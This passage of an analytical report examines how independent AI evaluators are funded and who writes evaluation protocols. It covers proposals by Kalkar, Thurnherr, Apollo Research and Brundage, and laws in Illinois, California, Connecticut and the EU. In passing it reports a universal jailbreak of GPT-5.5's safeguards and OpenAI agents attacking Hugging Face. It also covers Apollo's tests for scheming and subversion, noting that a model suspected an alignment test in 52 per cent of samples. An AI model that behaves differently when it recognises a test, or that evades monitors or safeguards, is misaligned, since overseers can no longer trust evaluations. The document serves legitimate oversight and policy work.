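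Donations remove that hope but bring in the donors' interests. State funding removes both but adds political risk. A minister who wants AI investment may not welcome a finding that delays a launch, and a government can cut an evaluator's budget as easily as a company can end a contract. Kalkar and colleagues look for a way to make evaluators financially independent without burdening taxpayers, and they list political and ideological conflicts among the subjects needing more research.

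### Two plans for a common fund

Koivula and Tlaie propose an AI Assessment Fund to which the leading companies would each contribute 0.05 per cent of their capital spending on general-purpose AI. They put that spending at $19 billion to $100 billion for top companies in 2025, so each would contribute roughly $10 million to $50 million, about what large American companies pay for a financial audit. Because the rate is fixed, the fund would grow with the industry's spending.

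Under the plan, the Frontier Model Forum would bring the founding members together and provide the initial funding. An independent non-profit would then run the fund with advice from industry and civil society. It would set conditions for assessors, such as a record in red-teaming and good security, and keep a list of approved evaluation methods. The fund would choose and pay the assessors, so no company could choose a lenient one. Assessors could report interference through a protected channel, and companies that retaliated would face sanctions.

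The fund would remove the direct commercial tie, the conflict that Koivula and Tlaie most want to end. They cite Arthur Andersen as a warning, because it earned millions in consulting fees from Enron while auditing its accounts. The fund would do less about conflicts arising from jobs and shares, so they also want profession-wide rules for those.

The plan is weakest where it depends on the companies' consent. As long as contributions are voluntary, a company that dislikes its assessments can stop paying, and it is unclear how a fund could punish a member that is free to leave. A legal levy would solve this. The companies would also have to be required to admit the assessor the fund sends. Otherwise, a developer could accept the payment system but refuse access to the assessors it fears.

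Kalkar and colleagues propose a way to finance independent verification organisations (IVOs), licensed expert bodies that would check whether an AI system meets set criteria. Some of the team work for evaluation organisations, so they have an interest in how such work is financed. The team starts by separating who pays from who evaluates, then treats collecting the money, allocating it, selecting qualified IVOs and paying each IVO as separate problems.

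Any one of these steps can fail even if the others work. If a fund collects the money properly but lets each developer choose any licensed IVO, the IVOs still compete for the developer's favour, because the developer decides who gets the work. In the Gujarat experiment, the researchers both paid auditors centrally and assigned them at random. The rate of pay also matters. An IVO that gets the same fixed sum for a two-day automated test as for a six-week uplift study has a reason to choose the automated test, whatever question the evaluation is meant to answer.

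Whoever divides the fund holds part of the design authority, even without writing any tasks, because the allocation determines which questions get answered. A fund that spends nine-tenths of its money on catastrophic risks will produce few studies of medical advice or hiring software. Kalkar and colleagues object to the current focus on catastrophic risk in leading companies' models and want IVOs to examine systems in everyday use as well. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a Forum member, similarly warns in *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* that a badly built system of assessment could neglect the harms that most affect people, or protect AI companies more than the public.

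Neither plan by itself gives evaluators control of the rest of the protocol. Kalkar and colleagues want IVOs to check AI systems against specified requirements, under an established framework and within a defined boundary, but not to decide which risks call for regulation. An IVO could thus have no financial ties to a developer and still apply a framework that the developer had helped to write. In Koivula and Tlaie's plan, much of the authority over the protocol would lie with whoever drew up the list of approved methods, and Koivula and Tlaie want industry, academics and non-profits to contribute to that list. If the companies persuaded the others to approve a small budget of tokens for hacking tests, a well-paid assessor with no financial or personal ties to the company being assessed would still have to use it.

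## Who should write the protocol

Paying evaluators from a common fund does not give them control over their methods, because whoever approves those methods can still let developers shape them. Four proposals deal with authorship more directly. They differ on who drafts, approves and may change an evaluation, and who settles disputes.

Suppose a developer is about to release a model and claims that its safeguards stop people from using it to make biological weapons. Before anyone can test this claim, someone has to make it more precise. "People" might mean students who have never worked in a laboratory, or virologists with years of training. "Stop" might mean that the model refuses a plain request, or that its filters hold out against a skilled attacker for a month. Someone also has to decide what counts as dangerous help and how many successful attacks would show that the claim is false.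 According to Kalkar and colleagues, AI companies largely control these choices today, along with who runs the tests and how to interpret the results.

### Matching the author to the danger

Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, separate writing an evaluation from running it, and advise governments on who should do the writing. They describe four arrangements:

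- A government safety institute writes the evaluation alone. It can use classified information and does not depend on AI companies, but the work is expensive and does little to build up other evaluators.
- The institute hires outside experts and writes the evaluation with them. This adds specialist knowledge but takes more coordination.
- An institute, a foundation or an AI company gives grants to third parties, who write evaluations independently. Several teams can then experiment and replicate each other's work, but the funder has less control over quality.
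- The AI company writes the evaluation. This is cheap and draws on a lot of expertise, but the company has a conflict of interest.

The abstract mentions nine criteria for choosing between these arrangements, but the text numbers only eight. Four concern the danger: the expertise it requires, whether the information is secret, how urgent the evaluation is, and whether the evaluation's author has good reasons to want to prevent the harm. The other four concern the method: the access it needs, its cost, the technical skill it requires, and how easily a public body could verify that the evaluation works. A government would first identify who could write the evaluation, then choose the most suitable candidate, considering speed and independence.

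Thurnherr and colleagues' memo includes two biological examples, which they would assign to different organizations. The first evaluation tests whether a model will give detailed instructions for advanced weapons, using deep access to the model and attacks on its safeguards. They would have government bodies write it in-house because it may need classified information. The second is an uplift study of whether the model helps people by explaining information that is already public. For this, they would fund several third parties and perhaps also require AI companies to write evaluations that others can verify.

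The developer's claim covers both dangers, so a government institute would write the test for the skilled attacker and biologists with grants would write the one for the untrained student. The developer might write a third test itself. The developer would also decide which version of the model the others received and when, unless a public body set the terms of access.

Thurnherr and colleagues add a check for tests written by someone whose interests differ from the public's. They ask whether a public body would notice if the evaluation didn't work, and how long that would take. Such a failure is hard to notice in a test of safeguards, because attacks may rarely succeed either when the safeguards are strong or when the attacks are weak. To find out which, a public body has to try stronger attacks of its own, which means writing much of the evaluation it hoped to delegate.

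The memo is less detailed on what happens after a government has assigned the work. It suggests that public bodies could negotiate access on behalf of third parties, and that developers might have to register their internal safety tests in advance, which would make it harder to drop an unwelcome one quietly. Public bodies could also require AI companies to give third parties or government institutes access to a model, but the memo describes no procedure for settling disputes over that access. Its 15 authors include staff of Apollo Research and SecureBio, which might receive such grants, and of the British government's institute, which might do the in-house work. (The memo also warns that not every author agrees with every point.)

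### A plan with an arbitrator behind it

Kalkar and colleagues go further into procedure. Under their system of licensed independent verification organisations (IVOs), the evaluator writes the protocol as a pre-evaluation plan, and other bodies check it:

1. IVOs compete for a job by submitting plans. Each plan identifies the question, the version of the system, its intended use, the people it affects, the proposed methods and the evidence needed to reach a conclusion. It also describes the access required and for how long.
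2. A committee working for the fund that pays for evaluations oversees the choice of IVO. The developer can give technical advice on the call for proposals, and can object to an IVO that has a documented conflict of interest or lacks the right qualifications, but it has no vote.
3. An oversight body decides whether the information the IVO wants is proportionate to the question and the risk. The IVO records the plan before testing begins.
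4. A developer that objects to a request for information must propose an alternative. If the two sides can't agree, an arbitration authority makes a final, legally binding decision.
5. The IVO may change its plan but has to document and justify each change. If a request for more information alters the scope, the budget or the criteria for a decision, the oversight body reviews the alteration.
6. The developer can correct problems or dispute the findings. A panel of IVOs that took no part in the evaluation gives its opinion on technical disputes, and anything unresolved stays on the record.

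For the biological claim, an IVO might plan for biologists and jailbreak specialists to spend 300 hours attacking the filters that customers will get. It might also ask for records of conversations that the filters flagged. If the developer refused because the records contain customers' messages, it would have to offer an alternative, such as a sample with the names removed. The arbitrator would decide whether the sample was enough. Today, an evaluator that works by invitation can only accept such an offer or complain in public.

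The developer would still design the safeguards, choose when to submit the model and decide how to fix the problems the IVO found. It would no longer control the evaluation's question, the attacks or the text of the conclusion. The IVO's freedom would also be limited, because legislators would decide which uses of AI need an evaluation, and a standards body would set minimum requirements and approve testing methods.

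Evaluators sometimes can't reach a conclusion because they aren't shown what they need to see. Kalkar and colleagues want "insufficient evidence" to be a valid finding, so that a developer can't get a clean result by withholding information. The British AI Security Institute could have reported this finding for the final safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which it was unable to test properly. Transformer reports that the Institute had broken an earlier version of the safeguards in six hours with a universal jailbreak, a single attack method that works on many different requests.

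A finding of "insufficient evidence" removes the incentive to withhold evidence only if someone acts on it. Kalkar and colleagues want IVOs to supply evidence and leave the verdict to regulators, courts, insurers and buyers. A developer that expects to fail would still prefer this finding to a report that its filters don't work, as long as it can release the model either way. Delaying a release as much for missing evidence as for a failure would remove that advantage. But it would also punish some developers who had hidden nothing, because the evidence may not exist or someone else may hold it. Kalkar and colleagues cite the case of Michigan's unemployment agency, which depended on an outside company for data about its own algorithm and could not give state auditors credible and complete data in time.

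The procedure may also be too slow. A finding would apply only to the version tested, and Kalkar and colleagues note that leading laboratories release a new model about every two months. Bidding, review, testing and perhaps arbitration would have to finish within those two months, or the IVO would report on a model that customers no longer use. Most of the bodies involved also do not exist yet.

### Testing what the developer claims

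Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators verify or falsify a developer's safety claims and report publicly. The proposal covers only the danger that a model secretly works against its developer, so applying it to biology would extend its scope.

An evaluator who tests a claim can choose any method that might prove it wrong. The claim itself is a decision about scope, though, and its wording can decide the result before the testing starts. The developer in the example could word its biological claim in at least three ways:

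- "The launch version blocks every serious jailbreak that we have verified." The evaluator can confirm this without learning anything about jailbreaks the company has not found.
- "No universal jailbreak gets the model to help with biological weapons." One successful attack refutes this, but a failed search supports it only as far as the search was thorough.
- "An untrained person gets no further with the model than with a search engine." This needs an uplift study, which takes weeks.

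A developer can word a claim so that it will almost always be right. The number in a claim also affects how much testing it needs. If the developer claims that fewer than one harmful request in 1,000 gets through, an evaluator needs almost 3,000 independent attempts without a failure to support this at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. A claim of fewer than one in 100 needs only about 300.

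An evaluator that tests only the developer's stated claims would also miss whatever the developer leaves out. For example, a company could describe its public filters in detail but say nothing about customers who have permission to use the model without them, and the evaluator would not examine those customers.

Apollo Research has dealt with part of this by writing the claims itself. Its *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) listed claims that any developer must be able to make before it can safely continue. Six weeks later, OpenAI's announcement of its pilot with Apollo included four claims about subversion that were nearly the same. Apollo therefore chose the subjects, and OpenAI agreed to let it assess them.

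Two of the claims became narrower on the way. In October, Apollo wanted strong evaluations to "suggest that the model does not have a propensity for subversion". The November version, which thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes from OpenAI, is that such evaluations "do not elicit subversion". The October claim is about the model and the November one is about the outcome of tests. They come apart if a model behaves well because it recognises a test. This is a practical concern, because OpenAI reports that when Apollo tested whether GPT-5.5 would deliberately underperform, the model showed signs of suspecting an alignment test in 52 per cent of samples. (It answered correctly all the same.)

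The other, smaller change is from saying that subversive reasoning "would be detected" in October to saying that it "would be detectable" in November. A monitor that could catch such reasoning but does not cover every place where staff use the model would satisfy only the November wording. Apollo Research also wrote "detectable" in its announcement of the pilot, so the published texts don't show who wanted the change or whether anyone thought it important.

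A list written by an evaluator can also reflect that evaluator's interests. Apollo sells tools for monitoring AI agents, and one of its four claims is that monitoring works. The claim is sensible, but it would be better for a government institute or a standards body to write a list that every developer has to meet. A list for biological risks could require claims about untrained students, virologists and customers exempt from the filters.

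Apollo's pilot has no arbitrator. UA.News reports that OpenAI may withhold information if sharing it is technically infeasible, poses a security risk or would expose intellectual property, but has agreed not to conceal data merely because they are unfavourable. If Apollo thinks OpenAI is using one of these reasons as a pretext, it can explain the gap to readers. Kalkar and colleagues' plan would let Apollo take the dispute to someone with the power to order access.

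### Levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., January 2026) defines four AI Assurance Levels, which grade audits by how much confidence their results deserve. AAL-1 is a time-limited audit with restricted access, similar to today's better outside tests. At AAL-2 and AAL-3, auditors see progressively more non-public information and rely less on the company's word. AAL-4 requires continuous verification that would hold up even if the company tried to deceive the auditor. Governments might want this level of assurance before relying on an AI treaty.

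To check the biological claim, an AAL-1 auditor could attack the filters for a few weeks but would largely have to take the developer's word that customers get the same filters. At higher levels, the auditor would check this against internal records. At AAL-4, it would have to confirm for itself that the filters stay on after release and that nobody prepared a special version for the test.

The levels mainly describe whether an auditor can trust the evidence. An auditor could be certain which filters are running and still test them too weakly to find a flaw. The same paper separately calls for auditors to define the metrics and criteria instead of accepting the company's, which gives them control over the method. A reader who sees only "AAL-2" on a report would need to check that the auditor defined them.

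### What stays with the developer

| Proposal | Who drafts | Who approves or changes the draft | Who settles disputes | What the developer still decides about the biological claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thurnherr and colleagues | An institute or third parties with grants, perhaps also the developer | The institute; a funder has less control over third parties | No procedure described, though a public body could negotiate or require access | Any tests of its own, and the model version and timing unless a public body sets them |
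| Kalkar and colleagues | The IVO | The IVO, with review by the oversight body | An arbitrator on access, a panel of other IVOs on findings | Safeguards, timing and corrections |
| Apollo Research | The developer states the claims, and Apollo designs the tests | Both sides agree on the claims, models and periods | Nobody, though Apollo can publish the limits | Much of the scope and wording, and what to withhold |
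| Brundage and colleagues | The auditor sets the metrics and criteria | Depends on the engagement | Depends on the engagement | At AAL-1, most of the evidence on what customers get; at AAL-4, little beyond the safeguards themselves |

Kalkar and colleagues' plan takes the most control over the method away from the developer, but it requires laws and new institutions. Apollo's approach is already in use because it requires only one willing company. The two would combine well. A public body could list the claims a developer must make, and an evaluator could write a plan for testing each one, with an arbitrator available if the developer refused access.

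Timing is the hardest decision to take away from the developer. A developer that finishes its biological filters on Thursday and releases the model on Monday leaves no time for an uplift study, whoever wrote the plan. Kalkar and colleagues' plan specifies how long access will last, so an arbitrator can enforce that period. But few developers will agree to leave finished filters unchanged for weeks while outsiders attack them, unless they have to.

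Developers can keep control of smaller decisions without anyone noticing. When the British institute broke GPT-5.5's safeguards, it chose the attack but tested it on malicious hacking requests that OpenAI had supplied. The jailbreak worked on all of them, so OpenAI's choice of requests did no harm. If the safeguards had held, readers would have needed to know whether those were the requests an attacker would care about.

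### Who writes the general standards

Most evaluators borrow parts of their protocols from general guidance on how to test, so whoever writes that guidance influences many evaluations. Two developers, an industry body and a group of governments have published such guidance.

In its May 2026 playbook, OpenAI advises evaluators to test any claim that safeguards resist experts against the strongest credible attack an expert could carry out within a defined budget, including any software the expert would build. Reports should describe which safeguards were on and how much effort the attackers made. OpenAI also wants evaluators to consider both the success rate and the cost of each success. If an attack works once in 100 attempts and each attempt costs $5, a success costs about $500 on average, so an attack with a low success rate can still be affordable.

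This is good advice, and much of it tends to make OpenAI's models look more dangerous. The playbook also warns, correctly, that an evaluator who allows too large a budget can overstate a danger, since a student can't spend what a government can. But the right budget depends on who the adversary is, and the playbook leaves that choice open. If a developer may define the adversary as a casual user, it can follow the advice exactly and pass with weak filters.

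OpenAI's commercial interest is clearer in its advice on comparing companies. For tests of coding agents, it suggests using Codex CLI, its own open-source harness, as a fixed setup for every company's models. OpenAI recognises that a harness built for each system and task would elicit more capability, but considers this impractical. A shared harness from one competitor could disadvantage the others' models, as Anthropic's tooling disadvantaged OpenAI's in 2025.

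The playbook also leaves out tests of misalignment and propensity, on the grounds that they need more work. Those subjects came to dominate the debate two months later, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI hopes the playbook will inform national and international standards. It says it has applied the principles in testing with the American and British institutes, whose work on safeguards against biological misuse led to improvements in its systems. A standard with the same scope would cover tests of biological safeguards well but offer little to an evaluator who suspects that a model is deceiving its developer.

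Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) describes a safety evaluation as a measure of how likely a model is to cause or contribute to harm, rather than what it can do. This includes harm the user did not intend, such as harm from a wrong answer about a drug dose. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* reports that Anthropic considers single prompts and refusal rates inadequate, and wants tests that follow a conversation as it develops. For the biological claim, this would mean testing the model with a user who begins with ordinary questions about viruses and moves towards dangerous ones over an hour. Anthropic admits that when it calls a model safer than the previous one, it means the model did better on evaluations "someone built".

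The Frontier Model Forum based its 2025 report on the practices of its member companies, which are developers. The report recommends outside assessment "where appropriate", as a complement to the developer's internal assessments of capabilities and safeguards. An evaluator that follows this approach starts from the developer's tests and claims, even if it later uses its own methods. The Forum's members benefit from this because a standard modelled on their existing practice would require them to change little.

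The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government institutes, does not sell AI models. Its guidance on automated tests makes it harder for evaluators to pick a convenient result, for instance through unseen test items and a record of every change. But governments want investment from AI companies and access to the companies' models. A few members also led the network's joint tests, so its guidance may reflect their priorities more than those of other members, such as Kenya or Canada.

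These documents agree on much, including the need to describe the setup and match it to the question. They are more useful for technical advice than for deciding which dangers to test or what result should delay a release. Developers have relevant experience with token budgets and broken tasks, but they have no comparable claim to decide how much help with a pathogen is acceptable.

### Plans and exploratory red-teaming

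Red-teamers often find their best attacks by following up on something odd. Listing every prompt in advance would make this harder, and is not how a real attacker would behave.

The need for a plan depends on what the red-teamers find. If they find a prompt that gets the model to explain how to make a pathogen more dangerous, others can repeat the attack under secure conditions, so it doesn't matter whether the plan mentioned it. If they find nothing, readers need to know how hard they tried. A plan for testing safeguards should therefore fix the amount of effort, the skills of the team and the conditions for stopping, but leave the choice of attacks open. Kalkar and colleagues allow such exploration as long as the report separates exploratory findings from planned tests.

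Their system could still discourage exploration, because payment depends partly on whether an IVO followed its approved plan, and larger changes need review. An evaluator with four working days, as SecureBio had for Astra, can't wait for a committee to review a change. A plan could avoid most of these problems by reserving part of the time, say 100 of the 300 hours, for whatever the team thinks is worth pursuing.

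### Keeping tasks out of training data

If an evaluator publishes its tasks, developers can train on them, deliberately or because the text ends up in data collected from the internet. OpenAI calls this contamination and recommends private or new tasks where possible. It also suggests checking whether a model can reproduce details of a task before solving it. Biology evaluators have a second reason for secrecy, because a malicious reader can learn what to ask from a good set of test questions.

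An evaluator can publish the method and keep the tasks private. For example, readers would know that a test used 200 requests from virologists, how the virologists chose them and how the evaluator scored the answers, but they would not see the requests. They would have to trust the evaluator on the quality of the requests, unless a second organisation could inspect them.

Keeping the tasks from the developer is harder. Kalkar and colleagues would give the developer the full report and record of its evaluation so that it can correct the problems. If the record includes the 200 requests, the developer can block only those and leave the model open to similar ones. A retest with the same requests would then show a large improvement, although the model would be little harder to attack. Kalkar and colleagues do ask for checks on related problems after a correction. A stronger protection would be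 to give the developer examples of each kind of failure, deposit the full set of requests with the oversight body and use new requests for the retest. Even so, a developer that runs the model on its own servers may be able to read every request during the first test, so the agreement has to restrict what the developer keeps.

### What outsiders know about the model

The objection that developers know their models best is serious for capability tests but weaker for safeguard tests, because attackers are outsiders too. The British institute strengthened its GPT-5.5 jailbreak with a harness it built using OpenAI's own Codex. Outsiders can also know more than the developer about the danger. NPR notes that specialised knowledge helps third parties think of new ways to probe a system. A virologist, for example, may see that an apparently harmless answer supplies a missing step.

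Evaluators can write the protocol themselves and still get much of the knowledge they lack from the developer's guidance and from reasoning traces, which METR and Apollo have used in OpenAI evaluations since GPT-5. An embedded evaluator can learn more, and *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* argues that working inside the company allows deeper and more flexible assessments with better security. It recommends continuous assessments, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. Continuous work would also give evaluators time to learn a developer's systems. The developer's advice could still be incomplete or wrong. In a capability test, an evaluator can guard against this by running both the developer's recommended setup and its own, then reporting the higher score.

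### One method for everyone

An official method makes results comparable, but it can make every evaluator miss the same weaknesses. Suppose three evaluators test the biological filters, and each has a 30 per cent chance of missing a certain weakness. If they work independently with different methods, the chance that all three miss it is $0.3^3$, or 2.7 per cent. If they share a method, and the method alone determines whether they find the weakness, the chance is 30 per cent, but their agreement will look just as convincing.

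Evaluators who share an outlook can have the same blind spot even without an official method. The Center for Democracy and Technology, as cited by Kalkar and colleagues, calls this danger a "monoculture". For example, three such teams might each write their own protocol, and all test whether a model helps create new pandemic viruses but not whether it helps poison a local water supply.

The science is also too unsettled to justify a single method. Chen, Rabanser and colleagues write in *Emerging trends in AI agent evaluation* that it remains unclear what makes an evaluation good or even what evaluators need to examine. They also point out that a result in one setting may not carry over to another, citing a METR trial in which AI tools slowed software developers down when people had expected a benefit. A biological test that measures only a model's answers could similarly mislead evaluators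 about what a student can do in a laboratory with the model's help.

A standard can set a minimum without prescribing the whole method. For the biological claim, it could require a test of the filters customers will get, a stated budget and at least one expert attack. Each evaluator would decide the rest. Thurnherr and colleagues recommend that governments publish guidance on which evaluations they expect, but warn that overconfident guidance could discourage third parties from experimenting. Kalkar and colleagues want requirements to grow as methods improve, and they want IVOs to disclose when no reliable method exists.

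Adding a second team with a different method is expensive. Chen and colleagues report that evaluating several agents on the hacking benchmark ExploitBench cost tens of thousands of dollars in usage credits. Kalkar and colleagues propose reserving part of the common fund for replication and retesting, which neither the companies that pay into the fund nor the original evaluator could veto. This money would be most useful if the second team wrote its protocol before seeing the first team's.

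## What laws and public commitments say about the method

Most proposals to have someone other than the developer set the evaluation protocol need legal backing. In 2026 several American states passed laws on outside evaluation of AI, and in August the European Commission gained the power to enforce the EU's rules for general-purpose models. These laws differ on whether a developer must accept an outside evaluator, who picks the evaluator, who sets the method and how independent the evaluator must be. Lawmakers have written much more about the evaluator's independence than about the evaluation method.

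### The annual audit in Illinois

In July 2026 Illinois became the third state, after California and New York, to impose safety and reporting duties on large AI developers. It went further than the other two by requiring developers to hire an independent auditor every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) covers companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train a model using more than $10^{26}$ computing operations. The audits begin on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first meets these conditions, whichever is later.

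Each company must write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", a document on how it manages catastrophic risks. The state itself defined these as risks of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or evading control.

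The developer decides nearly everything else in the protocol. The framework must describe how the company approaches "defining and assessing thresholds", its safeguards and its use of outside testers, but the Act prescribes no threshold, test or tester. For a hacking test, the developer still chooses the tasks, the harness and the pass mark, although the state has decided how large a disaster must be to matter.

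The definition excludes risks from information that is already public in much the same form outside AI models, so an uplift study that follows it would compare the new model with internet search or textbooks. Comparing the new model with last year's model would not fit the definition, and can make the uplift look smaller.

The developer picks the auditor and pays the fee, which must not depend on the result. Neither side may have "a financial interest in the other party". The Act requires only that the auditor's method be consistent with "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" and that the report describe it. The auditor gets all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. The developer may restrict note-taking and copying, and may require the auditor to read the materials on the developer's premises.

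The ban on financial interests applies only between a company and its own auditor. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025, so it could not hire Goodfire as its auditor while it kept the stake, but OpenAI could. The ban also doesn't mention gifts from a developer's employees, which made up almost two-fifths of Transluce's revenue in 2025. The auditor must, however, list conflicts of interest among the people who worked on the audit, and those lists may be more informative than the ban.

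Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It may redact to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws, and it must describe and justify what it removed. These grounds are narrower than the "other non-public information" in Transluce's agreement with OpenAI, though a company could call much of its testing a trade secret. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) reports that only the state's Attorney General can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For the smallest company the Act covers, $1 million is about 0.2 per cent of annual revenue.

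### An independent auditor with the developer's yardstick

The Illinois auditor checks whether the developer complied with the Act, which mostly requires the developer to follow its own framework. So even an auditor with no ties to the developer applies a standard that the developer wrote.

Suppose two companies run the same test honestly, and each finds that its new model raises the share of untrained people who can complete a key laboratory step from 10 to 20 per cent. Company A's framework requires extra safeguards when a model adds at least five percentage points, while Company B's requires them at 15. A adds the safeguards, B releases its model without them, and their auditors correctly report that each company followed its own framework.

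B could also have started with A's threshold and changed it. The Act allows this if the company publishes any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. The auditor then applies the new threshold.

The Act compares less well with financial auditing than its wording suggests, because Illinois has borrowed the auditing standards but has no equivalent of accounting principles. Auditing standards set out how an auditor checks a company's accounts, while accounting principles set out how the company must prepare them. Outside bodies write both. A company that wrote its own accounting principles could report a profit in most years, and an honest auditor would have to confirm it.

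The prospect of a penalty may also encourage companies to write vague frameworks. A company that carefully specifies its tests, for example by promising to run 100 tasks with 10 million tokens each, takes a greater legal risk than one that promises only to test for hacking by appropriate methods, because it is easier to check whether a specific promise was kept.

The audit would still be useful. Unlike OpenAI's four embedded assessors, an Illinois auditor has to check whether the company keeps its own safety commitments, and could catch a company that skipped a promised test or quietly ignored a bad score. The auditor's right to all necessary materials also gives some protection against an evaluation limited to what the developer chooses to show, which a survey report quoted by Kalkar and colleagues describes as "reviewing assertions with a stamp on them". Because the frameworks are public,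 B would have to defend a threshold three times as high as A's to anyone who compared the two.

The audit also happens once a year, regardless of when the company releases models. If it releases one every two months, each audit covers about six models, and most of them will have been in use for months before the auditor reports.

### California's designated and registered auditors

California's governor signed two laws on AI auditors on 9 September 2026. The first, which GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces in full, lets the state's Government Operations Agency designate expert auditors as independent verification organisations (IVOs). The agency has until 1 January 2028 to work out the criteria and application process.

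Here the evaluator proposes the method. An applicant must submit the "benchmarks, technologies, metrics, and methodologies" that it intends to use, and the agency considers whether the applicant has the expertise to choose them. The state can therefore turn down an applicant with poor methods, and it may suspend an IVO that doesn't follow appropriate standards. IVOs must also send the agency and the legislature a yearly summary of their methods and any relevant funding changes.

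However, the law says explicitly that no developer has to hire an IVO or undergo an audit. A developer that wants to hire an IVO can choose the designated one whose methods suit it best. The IVO may charge "reasonable market rates", as long as the payment doesn't depend on the findings.

An IVO must also have "no operational or management dependence on the party being assessed". Read strictly, this would rule out everyone who tests unreleased models, because they depend on the developer for access. Anthropic's own definition of independence would rule them out too. A sensible reading would let IVOs depend on a developer for access but forbid the developer from using that access to influence their conclusions. The law separately requires IVOs to reach their conclusions free from the assessed party's control.

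An earlier version of the bill gave the state a larger role. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, that version would have created an AI Standards and Safety Commission, and its definition of an audit included assessments against an "advanced safety standard". Neither is in the law that the governor signed. Instead, the agency must convene working groups to help identify standards, and their members must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. Developers' staff will therefore have a formal say in the standards for their own evaluators, though rivals may object to a standard that favours one of them.

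The second law concerns auditors' conduct. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) describes a public registry due by 1 January 2029, after which nobody may sell or carry out a covered AI audit in California without registering. SB 813 defines a covered audit as an audit of the internal controls, processes or systems that an AI company needs to comply with state law. Registered auditors may not negotiate for a job with a company while auditing it, and may not accept an audit if a financial, business or other tie would reasonably be expected to impair their independence. Members of the public can report misconduct, and the agency can remove an auditor from the registry.

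If METR's study of Anthropic had been a covered audit, this rule would have barred the METR evaluator who was discussing a job with the company during the study. Earlier drafts were stricter and would have stopped auditors from joining a company within 12 months of auditing it, and from auditing a company that had employed them in the previous 12 months. In the final version, an auditor can start talking to the company about a job the day after the audit ends. The general rule on impairing ties might still exclude someone who had left the company a month before the audit, but it is more open to dispute than a fixed period.

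The registry does not specify which tests an auditor should run. California already requires large developers to write, publish and follow their own safety framework, so an auditor checking compliance with that law would face the same difficulty as in Illinois.

### Connecticut's pilot and the federal bills

Connecticut has gone further than any other state towards a public standard. Kalkar and colleagues report that HB 5222, passed there in May 2026, set up a pilot in which the Department of Consumer Protection can approve up to five IVOs to assess AI systems against the state's standards of risk and harm. Taking part is voluntary, but a company that passes can use the verification as supporting evidence in a civil case. In California, an audit that follows a standard identified under SB 813 is similarly relevant to a lawsuit over harm but does not decide it.

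A legal benefit gives companies a reason to volunteer, but also to look for a lenient evaluator. Suppose five IVOs apply the standard differently, and a doubtful system has an independent 30 per cent chance of passing with each. A company that could try all five would have an 83 per cent chance of at least one pass. The pilot can prevent this if it makes companies disclose failed attempts.

Two federal proposals would make outside assessment compulsory for the largest developers, but neither was law as of October 2026. The FRONTIER AI Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in July, would require an assessment every six months by an IVO licensed by the Department of Commerce. Under the bill, CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre, would also develop evaluation frameworks and standards. If CAISI did this well, the developer's framework would no longer be the only standard for the assessment.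 The bill would thus combine compulsory assessment, which Illinois has, with a public standard, which Connecticut is trying out.

The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act is only a discussion draft, released in June. It too provides for audits twice a year by IVOs, licensed mainly by CAISI, and it would protect the IVOs from lawsuits except over wilful misconduct. This could help evaluators who fear that a rich developer will sue over a harsh report, but it would also protect an evaluator who carelessly passed a dangerous model.

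The draft would also override some state laws on AI. Under Illinois's SB 315, a state agency can let developers comply with a federal law instead, but only if that law meets several conditions, including a requirement for independent audits at least roughly as strict as those in Illinois.

### The European Union's Code and the Commission's powers

Developers of general-purpose AI models can meet their duties under the EU's AI Act by following a Code of Practice, or show in another way that they comply. Like the Illinois law, the Code has each developer write its own framework, but it constrains the content more, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The framework must define measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that the developer's models have not yet reached. It must also include safety margins in case testers failed to elicit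 some abilities or someone gets around the safeguards. The developer must consider a set list of risks and give the EU's AI Office the unredacted framework.

The Code lists suitable types of evaluation, such as benchmarks, adversarial testing and uplift studies, and also calls for open-ended testing. The developer chooses among the listed types, so it could satisfy the Code with a good uplift study or, on a generous reading, with a benchmark that provides little evidence of what an untrained person can do.

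The Code gives outside evaluators stronger rights after a model's release than the American laws do. Developers that sign it must give enough independent external evaluators free access to their most advanced models, including versions with minimal safety restrictions. They may not train on what the evaluators type or the model's answers without consent, or take legal or technical action against evaluators who test and publish in good faith. Evaluators should normally be able to publish within 30 business days, although a developer can ask for longer when the risk is high.

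An academic with this access could choose her own hacking tasks and run them on a helpful-only model. Until now, that has usually required an invitation on the developer's terms. Developers still select the evaluators, but they must publish their selection criteria. An academic who meets the criteria and gets no answer would at least have grounds to complain.

The Code's appendix on evaluations also calls for independent external evaluations before release, unless the model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already been fully assessed, or the developer looked for qualified evaluators in good time and could not appoint any. The comparison in the first exception rests largely on the developer's own evidence, so a weak test could exempt the developer from the outside evaluation that might have revealed the weakness. The second exception is reasonable in a field with so few experts.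 But a developer that offers four days and poor access will also have trouble finding a qualified evaluator, and the AI Office would have to look at the terms of the offer to distinguish this from a real shortage of evaluators.

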